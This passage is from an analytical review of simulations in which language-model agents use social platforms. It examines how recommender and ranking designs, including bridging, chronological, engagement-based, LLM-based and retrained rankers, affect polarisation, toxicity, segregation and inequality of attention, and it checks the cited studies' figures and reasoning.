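The pattern mostly held in other settings. In a network of five tight communities, polarisation rose by between 0.072 and 0.144 from a baseline of 0.60. Most runs with other language models, and most on the topics of public transport, online study and online shopping, also ended with more polarisation when recommendations were on.

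The prompt may affect how large the increase is. It tells agents that an agreeing post can strengthen their conviction and that a strongly opposing one can provoke them into moving further away, but also that one post usually changes little and that they should not automatically react in either way. In separate tests, agents who read a post from the opposite side became more extreme in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. The prompt is the same with and without recommendations, so it can't explain the difference by itself. But with a prompt that encouraged compromise, the same extra exposures might have produced a smaller increase, or even a decrease.

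### More exposures or different ones?

The recommendations also gave agents much more to read. Without them, a post reaches about five readers. Each connection has two ends, so adding 200 connections to a network of 100 agents raises the average number of contacts by four. Both methods therefore increase a post's reach to about nine readers. Over 200 steps, that makes roughly 1,800 exposures instead of 1,000. Some of the increase in polarisation might come from this alone, since the runs without recommendations could be at an earlier stage of the same process.

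Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested this by stopping each run with recommendations once it had as many exposures as the corresponding run without them. This took 113 steps on average, close to the 111 expected from the arithmetic above. The gap in polarisation shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08.

| Condition, with exposures matched | Polarisation | Average distance from neutral | Reinforcing interactions |
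|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.64 | 0.80 | 89 |
| New connections, Jaccard | 0.68 | 0.85 | 116 |
| New connections, random walk | 0.69 | 0.86 | 128 |
| Extra readers, Jaccard | 0.68 | 0.85 | 97 |
| Extra readers, random walk | 0.72 | 0.87 | 105 |

With extra readers chosen by random walk, the increase fell from 0.12 to 0.08, so about a third of the original effect seems to come from the larger number of exposures. The remainder is less certain than the original result because the study gives confidence intervals for the paired differences only where exposures were not matched. Polarisation also varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a gap of 0.04 across ten runs could be chance.

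Matching the number of exposures also means that they come from fewer posts, and probably from fewer authors. The shortened runs have about 113 posts with nine readers each, while the runs without recommendations have 200 posts with five readers each. A cleaner test would give each post four extra readers chosen at random. Comparing those runs with the baseline would show the effect of more exposures, and comparing them with the recommender runs would show the effect of choosing similar readers.

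Other simulators have tried random selection, though not as part of this design. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports less polarisation when agents see randomly chosen neighbours than when they see like-minded ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced their interest-based recommendations with random or popular posts, the simulation matched the real spread less well. That comparison changes more than relevance, because the candidate pool includes many posts on other subjects. A random recommender therefore probably shows agents fewer posts about the ICLR leak, even if it recommends as many posts in total.

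When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues increased the number of recommendations, opinions generally polarised faster, but very large numbers sometimes led to less polarisation at the end than moderate ones. The researchers suggest that the additional exposures brought together agents who disagreed. This is plausible in a network of 100 agents, because a recommender that adds four readers to a post can pick the most similar ones, whereas one that adds 80 has to include almost everybody. A study that tested only one number of recommendations could therefore find an increase or a decrease in polarisation, depending on the number.

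Agents in the simulation also accept every suggested connection and read every recommended post, whereas people ignore most of what a platform suggests. If agents read only one in four of the extra posts, each post would have about six readers instead of nine, and the effect would probably be smaller. People may also be more willing to read posts they expect to agree with, which would make the extra exposures fewer but more one-sided. The simulation can't show whether the drop in exposures or their one-sidedness would matter more.

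All the new connections are in place before the first post, whereas a real platform might introduce recommendations after its users have formed a network. Koley and Digrajkar tested the effect of timing with rule-based agents instead of language models, switching recommendations on at step 10 in some runs and step 40 in others. Transitivity, which measures how often two contacts of the same user are connected to each other, differed by 10% between the two, while engagement differed by less than 8%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the early or the late start produced more clustering, so the result is useful only as a warning that the starting point matters. The difference also shrank to 6% with 5,000 agents.

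### A recommender in an almost empty network

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *PolicySim* with a more realistic recommender. It combines posts from followed accounts, posts similar to what the agent has written or reacted to before, and popular headlines. The agents are language models trained on real users' behaviour. They discuss anti-abortion legislation as news arrives about the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. After every round, the program uses another prompt to classify each agent's stance as −1, 0 or +1, then averages the result with the agent's earlier stances, giving the past a weight of 0.8.

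The standard deviation of these stances grew over time both with and without the recommender, but it grew more with it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the recommender showing agents increasingly similar content, which reinforced their beliefs. That may be right, but they did not match the number of exposures between the two conditions, and in this simulation it could differ greatly. The starting network has 924 accounts and only 302 follow links. Those links can connect at most 604 accounts, so at least a third of the agents start with none. Without a recommender, these agents may see little besides the news. The comparison could therefore be closer to using a social network versus barely using it than to one kind of feed versus another.

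In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the original recommender with one that learns by trial and error which posts to show to whom. Its reward is higher when the reader engages with a post by someone they disagree with, and lower when the reaction is toxic. The share of interactions between agents with opposing stances rose from 4% under the original recommender to 56% under the trained one, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, the researchers trained a filter that controls how likely each user's posts are to be shown, and the share of misinformation fell from 40% to 24%.

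A recommender therefore doesn't have to limit agents to meeting people who agree with them. But more contact between opponents did not bring their opinions closer together in this case. Huang and colleagues describe the spread of stances as reduced, yet the standard deviation they report was 0.47 with the original recommender and 0.48 with the trained one. The average stance rose from 0.01 to 0.38, so the agents became noticeably more favourable to anti-abortion legislation, although the recommender was not rewarded for that shift.

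## What changes when the ranking objective is swapped?

Swapping one ranker for another avoids the main problem with switching recommendations on and off. If both rankers fill a feed of the same length, agents see about the same number of posts, so a difference in the results should come from which posts they see. In simulations, swapping rankers has greatly changed how evenly attention spreads among posts and users, but has had little effect on whom agents follow. An early study also found a large effect on how politely agents argue, though its prompts may have contributed to this effect.

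### Three feeds on a single day

Törnberg and colleagues ran what was probably the first test of this kind with language models as users. They compared three feeds. The followed feed ranked posts from followed accounts by likes plus comments, the open feed ranked everybody's posts the same way, and the bridging feed ranked everybody's posts by likes from the opposing party.

GPT-3.5 played all 500 agents. Their personas came from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of US voters, who said they used Twitter. Some agents each received 15 news stories from 1 July 2020, all from outlets their persona follows, and shared one with a comment. Agents then took turns reading the feed, liking posts and commenting on one, and their reactions affected what the next agent saw. A run covered about one day, in which roughly 150 agents liked and commented.

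An automated classifier, Perspective API, rated the toxicity of the conversations, meaning how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable they were. To measure contact between the parties, the researchers used the E-I index:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of interactions between members of different parties, and I is the number within a party. The index is −1 if all interactions stay within a party and +1 if they all cross party lines. For example, if 15 out of 100 comments cross party lines, the index is (15 − 85) / 100 = −0.70. The table converts each value back into a percentage.

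| Feed | Toxicity | E-I for comments | Cross-party comments | E-I for likes | Cross-party likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 0.09 | −0.89 | 6% | −0.97 | 2% |
| Open | 0.13 | −0.70 | 15% | −0.78 | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 0.33 | 67% | −0.18 | 41% |

The open feed had more than twice the followed feed's share of cross-party comments, but its toxicity was almost 50% higher, at about the average for English-language tweets from the United States. Törnberg and colleagues read the feed and found agents responding to upsetting posts from the other side. Each angry comment counted as engagement and moved the post up for the next agent. The bridging feed did not count comments, so angry replies could not raise a post's rank. It favoured subjects that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music, and it was even more civil than the followed feed, where agents mostly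 talked to their own side.

This explanation is plausible, but the bridging feed ignores both likes from the author's own party and all comments, while the open feed counts them. A feed ranked by everyone's likes would separate the two effects. If that feed were as civil as the bridging feed, a platform could get the same benefit by ignoring comments, without having to work out anyone's politics.

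The prompts may also have exaggerated the difference. Agents had to comment on exactly one post, which they had to agree or disagree with strongly enough to react emotionally. The prompt allowed them to swear, lie, threaten and make personal attacks. It told them to like only posts that they endorsed and felt positive about. A comment in this simulation therefore always signals strong feeling, so a ranker that counts comments will tend to reward provocation. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* argues more generally that researchers can, without meaning to, tune prompts until they guarantee a social outcome.

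The mix of parties could explain part of the rise in cross-party comments. The sample had more Democrats than Republicans, so a Republican's post could collect more likes from the opposing party than a Democrat's. Suppose there are 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, everyone comments equally often, and Republican posts fill the top of the bridging feed. Then 60% of comments come from Democrats replying to Republicans, and the E-I index is 0.20, even if nobody has become more interested in the other side. Törnberg and colleagues give one figure per feed and no margin of error, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

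### A platform that grows its own network

Two years later, *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested a wider range of rankers in a simulation where agents build the follow network by choosing whom to follow. The simulation again has 500 agents with personas from the election survey, this time played by GPT-4o-mini. Each condition has five runs of 10,000 steps.

At each step, the program picks an agent at random, and the agent may write a post about a news item, repost something from its timeline or follow another user. The timeline has ten posts, five from accounts the agent follows and five from strangers. In the base version, the ranker picks the strangers' posts from those with many reposts. Agents can't comment, so the simulation doesn't show whether a ranker makes arguments more hostile.

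Larooij and Törnberg looked at three outcomes, including political segregation, which they measured by applying the E-I index to follow links, and whether users with more partisan profiles get more followers and reposts. They call such a pattern the "social media prism", a term from the sociologist Chris Bail, because the extra attention to partisan users makes politics look more extreme than it is.

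The remaining outcome is inequality of attention, which they measured with the Gini coefficient:

Gini = average difference between two random accounts / (2 × average per account)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all accounts have equally many followers and close to 1 if one account has them all. The same formula works for reposts per post. With ten posts and ten reposts in total, the Gini is 0.90 if one post gets all the reposts and 0.50 if five posts get two each.

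The base platform was highly segregated and unequal. The E-I index averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of follow links crossed party lines. The top tenth of users held 75–80% of followers (Gini 0.83), and a tenth of the posts got 90% of reposts (Gini 0.94). The prism effect was weak. The correlation between partisanship and influence was 0.11 for followers and 0.09 for reposts, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in either.

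Some of this inequality would exist even if agents chose at random. There were only about 1.1 reposts per post, so if every repost had gone to a random post, a third of posts would still have had none, and the Gini would have been about 0.50. The average user had 6.9 followers, and random follows would have given a Gini of about 0.21. It is fairer to measure how much a ranker adds from these values than from zero.

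### Four ways of choosing strangers' posts

Larooij and Törnberg then changed how the ranker picks the five posts from strangers. The five from followed accounts stayed outside its control.

| How the ranker picks strangers' posts | Average followers | Followers of the top account | Reposts of the top post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High engagement (base) | 6.9 | 203 | 243 |
| Newest first | 6.9 | 56 | 57 |
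| Fewest reposts favoured | 7.4 | 132 | 121 |
| Political opponents favoured | 6.9 | 188 | 181 |
| Constructive wording favoured | 5.9 | 168 | 180 |

Chronological ranking, with the newest posts first, had the largest effect on inequality. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Agents followed and reposted about as much as before but spread their attention more widely, because popular posts no longer got extra exposures. In both cases, this removed about half of the inequality above the chance level. Some of the remaining inequality probably comes from the other half of the timeline, where accounts with many followers still reach more agents. Agents could also still see how many followers and reposts others had.

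Segregation did not fall, and the correlation between partisanship and influence rose. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are neutral. There is also a statistical explanation, because a correlation depends on how spread out the follower counts are:

correlation = extra followers per unit of partisanship × spread of partisanship / spread of followers

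The correlation depends on the spread (standard deviation) of follower counts as well as on how many extra followers partisan users have. Suppose a user whose partisanship is one standard deviation higher has two more followers on average. If the standard deviation of follower counts is 18, the correlation is 2/18, or 0.11. If it is 9, the correlation is 0.22, even though the advantage is still two followers. The top account fell from 203 followers to 56, so the spread must have narrowed considerably. The correlation could therefore have risen without any change in how much agents favoured partisan accounts. Reporting the number of extra followers would show whether the problem got worse.

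Favouring posts with few reposts also reduced inequality, though less than ordering posts by time did. It had no measurable effect on segregation or the prism.

Ranking posts by political opponents higher, with more weight for those whose views were further away, changed very little. Agents saw more posts from the other side but still engaged mainly with those from their own. In this simulation at least, showing agents a post was not enough to make them share it or follow its author.

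The fourth version's bridging ranker differs from the one in the 2023 study. It favours posts whose wording scores highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, regardless of who likes them. The E-I index moved from −0.84 to −0.74, which means the share of cross-party links rose from about 8% to 13%. One of the five base runs also ended at −0.74, so the improvement is not large compared with the variation between runs. Agents also followed fewer accounts. If the index covers every link, cross-party links rose from about 280 to 380, while links within a party fell from about 3,200 to 2,600. Part of the change in the index therefore comes from agents following fewer accounts in their own party.

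Only this version substantially weakened the prism. It also made attention slightly more unequal, because a small group of high-scoring posts received many of the exposures. A score based only on wording is the same for every reader, so the same posts rank highest for everyone, much as they do when the ranker counts reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg also tested hiding follower and repost counts and hiding users' biographies, neither of which changes the ranker. Both had little effect on segregation, inequality or the prism.

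### Do the problems arise without a recommender?

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". PPC Land's *social media platform interventions fail to address core structural problems researchers find* repeats this in the heading "Fundamental Problems Persist Without Algorithms".

This is wrong as a description of the base platform. Half of its timeline consists of strangers' posts that the ranker chose for their high engagement. Larooij and Törnberg themselves call this a proxy for algorithmic amplification, and they describe the chronological version as the one that removes algorithmic recommendations. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously and correctly, that the base platform lacks *complex* recommendation algorithms.

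The chronological runs are a better test of the claim. Segregation was no lower in these runs, so it didn't depend on ranking by engagement, and the claim holds. Inequality was much lower, so the ranker caused a large part of it, and here the claim is at best half true. The prism persisted, but it was weak to begin with.

Even the chronological version shows each agent five posts from accounts it does not follow. Larooij and Törnberg did not test a platform without recommendations, where agents would see only what the accounts they follow post and repost.

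They attribute the remaining problems to a feedback loop between sharing and following. Agents discover new accounts through reposts and follow some of them, and those accounts then appear more often in their timelines. If agents mostly repost their own side, the network will become more partisan. This could well be happening, but the experiment doesn't test it, because no condition breaks the loop, for example by hiding the original author of a repost. A simpler explanation for the segregation is that a language model with a partisan persona follows accounts that seem to share its politics. Hiding biographies wouldn't prevent this, because posts also reveal their authors' views.

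The choice of language model is another reason for caution. Larooij and Törnberg reran their base platform with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 and found the same general patterns, but their comparison of rankers uses GPT-4o-mini. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* tests its findings on personality more thoroughly, with seven design changes and a full repeat on a second family of models. It also cites earlier simulations in which collective effects disappeared or reversed once researchers enforced basic design principles.

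Larooij and Törnberg describe their results as upper bounds, since no company would adopt such extreme versions of these rankers. The scoring rules may be that extreme, but the ranker selected only half of the ten posts in each timeline, so a bridging ranker that selected all ten might have had a larger effect.

A platform's architecture and its ranker can interact, so it may also be a mistake to ask which of the two causes a problem. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) describes a simulation that tests two rankers, chronological and popularity-based, on each of four architectures, modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. As the title indicates, the ranker can affect information quality under some architectures but not others. If that is right, a result from a Twitter-like network may not apply to a platform like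 TikTok, where any user's post can reach any other user.

### Why bridging did more in 2023

Bridging looked like a near-complete success in the 2023 study and a modest one in the 2025 study. The two results are compatible because the studies gave the ranker different amounts of control and measured different things.

In the 2023 simulation, the bridging ranker chose the whole feed, and each active agent had to comment on one of its posts. If most of those posts came from the other party, most comments would cross party lines almost automatically. In the 2025 simulation, every agent that followed enough accounts had five posts from those accounts to choose from, and it could also ignore the timeline and write about the news.

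Following someone also differs from commenting, because a person may reply to an opponent once, even politely, without wanting to read their posts every day. The 2023 network was fixed, so Törnberg and colleagues couldn't observe whether friendlier exchanges led agents to follow the other side. More contact also doesn't guarantee more agreement, as Huang and colleagues had already shown with the recommender they trained.

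The two rankers also define bridging differently. A like from an opponent shows that the post appealed to at least one person on the other side, whereas a high score for empathy or reasoning shows only that a classifier rated the wording highly. A thoughtful post can still argue for something that the other party rejects. Until someone runs both rankers on the same platform, we can't tell whether the 2025 version had a smaller effect because of how it scored posts or because of the surrounding design. Experiments with people suggest modest effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports an average reduction in affective polarisation of 0.03 standard deviations across its alternative rankers.

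### Ranking posts when agents have no preferences

In both studies, the ranker's effect is hard to separate from the language model's tendency to choose certain posts. Morini and colleagues removed that tendency by having agents choose posts from the feed at random. They ran each of Y Social's seven feeds ten times with 1,000 agents on each of two fixed networks. One network has hubs, a few accounts with very many connections, while most accounts in the other have a similar number.

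They counted how many exposures each post and each author received and calculated the Gini coefficient for both. They also measured coverage, the share of recent posts, or of their authors, that appeared in at least one feed. The table gives the results for the network with hubs. It omits item-based collaborative filtering, which performed almost exactly like the user-based version. Feeds marked "mostly followed" take 60% of their posts from followed accounts.

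| Feed | Gini, posts | Gini, authors | Coverage, posts | Coverage, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.68 | 0.26 | 38% | 100% |
| Most reactions first | 0.99 | 0.73 | 2% | 51% |
| User-based collaborative filtering | 0.19 | 0.24 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mostly followed, newest first | 0.57 | 0.33 | 93% | 100% |
| Mostly followed, most reactions first | 0.84 | 0.72 | 74% | 100% |
| Linear Ranker | 0.46 | 0.42 | 98% | 100% |

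When the ranker put the posts with the most reactions first, fewer than 2% of posts reached anyone, and about half of the authors reached no one. A small group of posts received roughly 850 to 1,050 exposures each. The agents reacted at random, so these posts were no better than the others but had collected a few reactions early. The rank correlation between a post's reactions in its first ten hours and its later exposures was 0.98.

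A ranker can therefore produce extreme inequality without any contribution from human nature or partisan personas. This makes Larooij and Törnberg's emphasis on causes other than the ranker less convincing for inequality, though it is consistent with their finding that some inequality remains in a chronological feed.

A chronological feed also affects which posts get seen. More than 60% of posts never reached anyone, probably because the whole platform shares a single list of the ten newest posts. In a busy hour, newer posts can push one off the list before anybody reads it. Drawing each agent's feed mostly from followed accounts raised the share of posts that reached someone to 93%, since agents with different contacts see different lists.

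Adding followed accounts to the popularity-based feed raises coverage of posts from 2% to 74%, but the Gini for authors barely changes, from 0.73 to 0.72. Different authors benefit, however. With the platform-wide ranker, an author's number of connections has no clear effect on the outcome. When most of the feed comes from followed accounts, luck matters less and existing advantage matters more, with the best-connected authors each gaining around 10,000 exposures over the 60 days compared with the equivalent chronological feed.

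This effect depends on the network. Without hubs, the same feed gives a Gini of only 0.43 across authors, because few authors have a large head start. A simulation that starts with an evenly connected network could therefore make such a ranker look much fairer than it would be on a platform with celebrities.

The Linear Ranker spreads attention more evenly across posts but less evenly across authors. Compared with the chronological feed of mostly followed accounts, it lowers the Gini for posts from 0.57 to 0.46 and raises the Gini for authors from 0.33 to 0.42. Whether a researcher concludes that it spreads attention more fairly would therefore depend on which of the two they measured.

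Collaborative filtering has the best figures in the table, but they probably wouldn't carry over to a real platform. The simulated agents like things at random, so they have no shared tastes for it to find. Its suggestions are nearly arbitrary and differ from agent to agent, which spreads exposures very evenly. Real users often like the same popular things, and Morini and colleagues cite earlier research in which collaborative filtering trained on such data increased the advantage of popular items.

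### Putting emotional posts first

Münker and Rettinger's *twony* presents a simulator with a ranker that, unlike these, rewards emotion directly. The simulator runs in a web browser, and its personas come from tweets from 2023 by X users who reacted to politicians and news outlets. All agents share one feed, which is either chronological or ordered by emotional intensity. When an agent replies, the program picks the post at random from those near the top of the feed.

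A classifier scores each post for joy, optimism, trust, anger, fear and pessimism, then combines these scores into a positive and a negative value. By default, both values raise a post's rank, so an angry post can rank as high as a joyful one. Users can set each weight anywhere between −1 and +1. For example, they could keep the reward for positive emotion and penalise negative emotion, which would be a more interesting comparison than ranking by emotion against ranking by time alone.

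Münker and Rettinger say that the emotion-first ranker can amplify emotional contagion and contribute to polarisation, but they report no measurements of the difference. They present *twony* as a demonstration tool, so it is more useful for trying out a ranker than as evidence.

Anyone using the platform for an experiment would have to choose the outcome measure carefully, because the classifier that ranks the posts also measures how emotional the discussion is. The posts agents see will become more emotional by definition, since the ranker puts emotional posts first. The informative measure is whether the posts agents write also become more emotional. The shared feed is a further limitation. Münker and Rettinger describe echo chambers as one result of emotional ranking, but agents who all see the same posts can't separate into groups with different information, so the whole platform could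 at most become a single echo chamber.

### The same swap can help and harm

The table lists the main swaps by outcome. "Better" means less toxicity, segregation or inequality, less influence for partisan users, more contact between parties, or wider coverage.

| Study | Change in ranking objective | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and colleagues | Followed feed to open feed, both by likes plus comments | Cross-party comments | Better: 6% to 15% |
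| | | Toxicity | Worse: 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Likes plus comments to likes from the opposing party | Cross-party comments | Better: 15% to 67% |
| | | Toxicity | Better: 0.13 to 0.07 |
| Larooij and Törnberg | High engagement to newest first | Inequality of followers | Better: Gini 0.83 to 0.51 |
| | | Segregation | No improvement |
| | | Correlation between partisanship and influence | Worse |
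| Larooij and Törnberg | High engagement to constructive wording | Segregation | Slightly better: E-I −0.84 to −0.74 |
| | | Correlation between partisanship and influence | Better |
| | | Inequality of attention | Slightly worse |
| Larooij and Törnberg | High engagement to posts by opponents | All three outcomes | Little change |
| Morini and colleagues | Newest first to most reactions first | Coverage of posts | Worse: 38% to 2% |
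| | | Inequality among authors | Worse: Gini 0.26 to 0.73 |
| Morini and colleagues | Mostly followed, newest first, to Linear Ranker | Inequality among posts | Better: Gini 0.57 to 0.46 |
| | | Inequality among authors | Worse: Gini 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Münker and Rettinger | Newest first to most emotional first | Emotional contagion | Reportedly worse, without figures |

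## What changes when the ranker is a language model or learns from its users?

Almost every ranker discussed so far follows a formula, and a researcher who wants a different feed has to change a number in it. A ranker can also be a language model that reads the posts and follows an instruction, such as to recommend the most informative ones, or a statistical model that researchers retrain on what users have chosen. A language-model ranker adds preferences that nobody specified, and a retrained ranker can pick up the preferences of whichever language model simulates its users.

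### Telling the ranker what to favour

The social network Bluesky has an app called Attie that uses Anthropic's Claude to build a feed from a user's description. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) cite Attie as one reason to study which posts language models select when ranking. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on real posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model ranked its top ten from 100 randomly drawn posts. It received at most the first 200 characters of each post and no information about the author, the likes or the reader.

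The researchers gave the models six instructions. The neutral one was "Rank these posts." The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, get the most engagement, inform people or start a debate. With 100 trials for each combination of model, platform and instruction, the models judged 540,000 posts, counting repeats, and selected 54,000.

In this study, a classifier scores the polarisation of each post's text from 0 to 1. The selected posts scored higher than the pool by 0.23 when the instruction asked for debate, 0.21 when it was neutral, 0.16 when it asked for engagement and 0.15 when it asked for information. Pagan and colleagues say that this preference for polarising posts held across all configurations, which slightly overstates the result. Under the other two instructions, the average increase was only about 0.02, and some combinations of model and platform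 showed a decrease. The preference usually held when the instruction changed, but its size varied about tenfold.

It is also unclear how well this score measures division. On each platform, the average score almost equals the share of posts about news and social concerns: 0.45 and 45% on Twitter/X, 0.80 and 78% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% on Reddit. On Twitter/X, the debate instruction raised the score by 0.41 and the share of such posts by 42 percentage points. The classifier may therefore mostly detect whether a post is about public affairs. If so, a model that picks calm news reports over posts about everyday life would count as amplifying polarisation.

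Toxicity depended much more clearly on the instruction. The pools had an average toxicity of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for engagement raised this by 0.095 among the selected posts, and asking for information lowered it by 0.087. The request for engagement raised toxicity by 0.138 with Claude and 0.120 with Gemini, but only 0.028 with GPT-4o mini. The selected posts were also most negative in sentiment under the engagement instruction and slightly positive under the information instruction.

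For Twitter/X, the researchers had two other language models infer each author's politics. Left-leaning authors made up 18% of the pool and gained 9 percentage points on average, while right-leaning authors made up 43% and lost 4. The paper describes this as inverting the platform's political composition, but right-leaning authors still had the larger share, at about 39% to 27%. The instruction mattered here too, with left-leaning authors gaining 17 points when the ranking models were told to look for debate and none when told to look for viral posts. The sample had only 279 Twitter/X authors, so a few prolific ones could have influenced these figures considerably.

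### Whose posts the models select

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) replaced the inferred labels with survey answers. Its 10,000 posts came from 1,000 Twitter/X users who had told a polling company their age, gender, politics and six other characteristics. The instructions and two of the three models were the same as before.

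The models again preferred posts that were longer, more negative, or about news and social issues. This affected whose posts they selected, even when they saw only the text. People aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points. A plausible reason is that 49% of their posts were about news and social issues, compared with 15% among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Both ends of the political spectrum gained in this sample, the left by 3.8 points and the right by 2.6, while centrists lost 4.9. *Polarization by Default* could hardly have detected this pattern, because it labelled almost nobody as near the centre and 37% of the pool as "unknown". The unknown group lost 5 points, which would be consistent with a penalty for people who rarely write about politics.

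In some conditions, the prompt also included likes, retweets and follower counts, which generally made the selection more unequal. When the prompt contained only text, the authors the models selected had 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for the rest. When it included a post's likes and retweets, the average for selected authors rose to about 116,000. A few huge accounts dominate these averages, and the median user in the sample had 133 followers. A language-model ranker can therefore favour what is already popular even if no one has written popularity into a formula. Adding the authors' survey answers to the prompt changed little.

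The source of the demographic skew also depended on the instruction. Pagan and colleagues attribute 72% of the skew under the debate instruction to the text alone. Under the engagement instruction, the text accounted for 29%, and likes, retweets and follower counts accounted for 58%.

### Personalising from a viewing history

Unlike these two audits, *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) had the ranker personalise for individual people, using 9,848 YouTube sessions from 97 Americans. Each session combines ten videos that a person watched with the 30 that YouTube's sidebar recommended next. Automated accounts collected the recommendations by replaying people's viewing histories.

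Three language models then reordered the 30 videos. One prompt's only criterion was how well the videos matched the viewing history. The other added instructions to include a wider range of topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down.

The study measures the result with the AUC, the probability that a video of a given kind ranks above one of any other kind. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking favours neither. The main results, in the table, cover only right-leaning viewing histories because there were few left-leaning ones.

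| Kind of video | YouTube's own order | Personalising prompt | Prompt with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the viewer's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Shares the viewer's political lean | 0.50 | 0.59–0.71 | Lower than with the personalising prompt by 0.13–0.24 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme (GPT-4o mini) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme (Qwen3.8) | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
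| Conspiratorial or extreme (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

A few sentences in the prompt therefore made a large difference, and the constrained ranking still matched viewers' topics better than YouTube's own order did. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that didn't move conspiratorial or extreme videos up when personalising. Its safety training may be the reason, since it refused 590 of 600 requests to prioritise partisan videos in a separate test.

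The problem also occurs without a language model. Ghasemian and colleagues tested a simpler ranker that ordered the videos by how similar their embeddings were to those of the viewing history. It scored 0.69 for shared political lean and 0.68 for conspiratorial or extreme videos, so closely matching someone's history seems to be enough to cause the problem. OASIS's X mode also ranks strangers' posts by embedding similarity and may have the same tendency.

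The label "conspiratorial or extreme" is imprecise. In a check against human judgements, 38% of the videos the classifier flagged were false alarms, and the annotators often disagreed with one another.

### From selecting posts to running a platform

All three audits use fixed pools, and nobody reacts to the selection, so they show what a ranker selects but not how a platform would change if it used that ranker. Readers might skip the polarising posts, or they might reply angrily, which could lead a ranker that uses engagement data to promote those posts further. The pool would also change as authors learned what the ranker selects and wrote for it, as the rewriting model in CHASE did.

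*SimSpark* (2025) describes a language-model ranker inside a running simulation, where agents follow each other and write new posts. When an agent posts, a language model rates, from 1 to 10, how likely the platform is to recommend the post to each of the other agents. The author's followers see the post, as do agents whose rating is above a threshold. The prompt doesn't include an objective for the platform, so the model has to supply one. In *Polarization by Default*, the instruction without an objective produced some of the most skewed selections. The method is also hard to scale, because each post on a platform with 1,000 agents needs almost 1,000 ratings.

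### A ranker that retrains on its users' choices

The other kind of ranker learns from the agents in a loop:

1. The ranker, trained on past choices, gives each agent a short list of items.
2. The language model playing the agent reacts to the list, for example by picking one item.
3. The program adds the reactions to the training data and retrains the ranker.
4. The retrained ranker produces the next lists, and the cycle repeats.

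When the ranker learns from its users, a like changes the ranker itself, so one agent's choice can affect which other items the ranker recommends to agents with similar histories. In Y's popularity feeds, a like changes only the score of the post that received it.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* runs the loop 15 times with products from Amazon. In one experiment, 4,905 agents choose among 2,420 office products, and in the other, 19,412 agents choose among 11,924 toys and games. Each agent starts with a real customer's history, sees five products per cycle and has to pick one.

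The study compares two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. Traditional recommenders score each product, while generative ones represent each product as a short series of codes, ordered roughly from broad to specific. They recommend a product by generating its codes one at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence.

One of the study's measures of diversity is entropy:

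Entropy = −sum of p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of an agent's list that belongs to a given category. A list of five products from five different categories has an entropy of 1.61. The entropy is 0.50 if four of the products come from the same category, and zero if all five do. Entropy fell over the 15 cycles in almost every case, and the early drops were sharpest under the traditional recommenders. The exception was OneRec with toys, where entropy at the finest level of categories stayed about 50% above its starting value.

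The table also shows overlap and the Gini coefficient. Overlap is the Jaccard score of two agents' lists, here computed on products instead of contacts. Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly exposures are spread across products.

| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini for toys, first to last cycle |
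|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.60 to 0.91 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.90 to 0.92 |

The paper concludes that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing what users see. The overlap figures for office products support this, but those for toys are mixed, since OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four recommenders. Both generative recommenders also distributed exposures among toys more unequally than the traditional ones did. Exposure among office products was very unequal under every recommender, with final Gini coefficients of at least 0.966.

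With office products, TIGER settled on a few broad groups but still varied its recommendations within them. The ten most common first codes, which represent broad groups, accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. The entropy of its most specific codes fell by only 13%.

The study has no run with a fixed ranker. Agents' histories grow every cycle, which alone could change the recommendations, so we can't tell how much of the narrowing comes from retraining. Each configuration also has only one run.

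### Short videos and choices that nobody made

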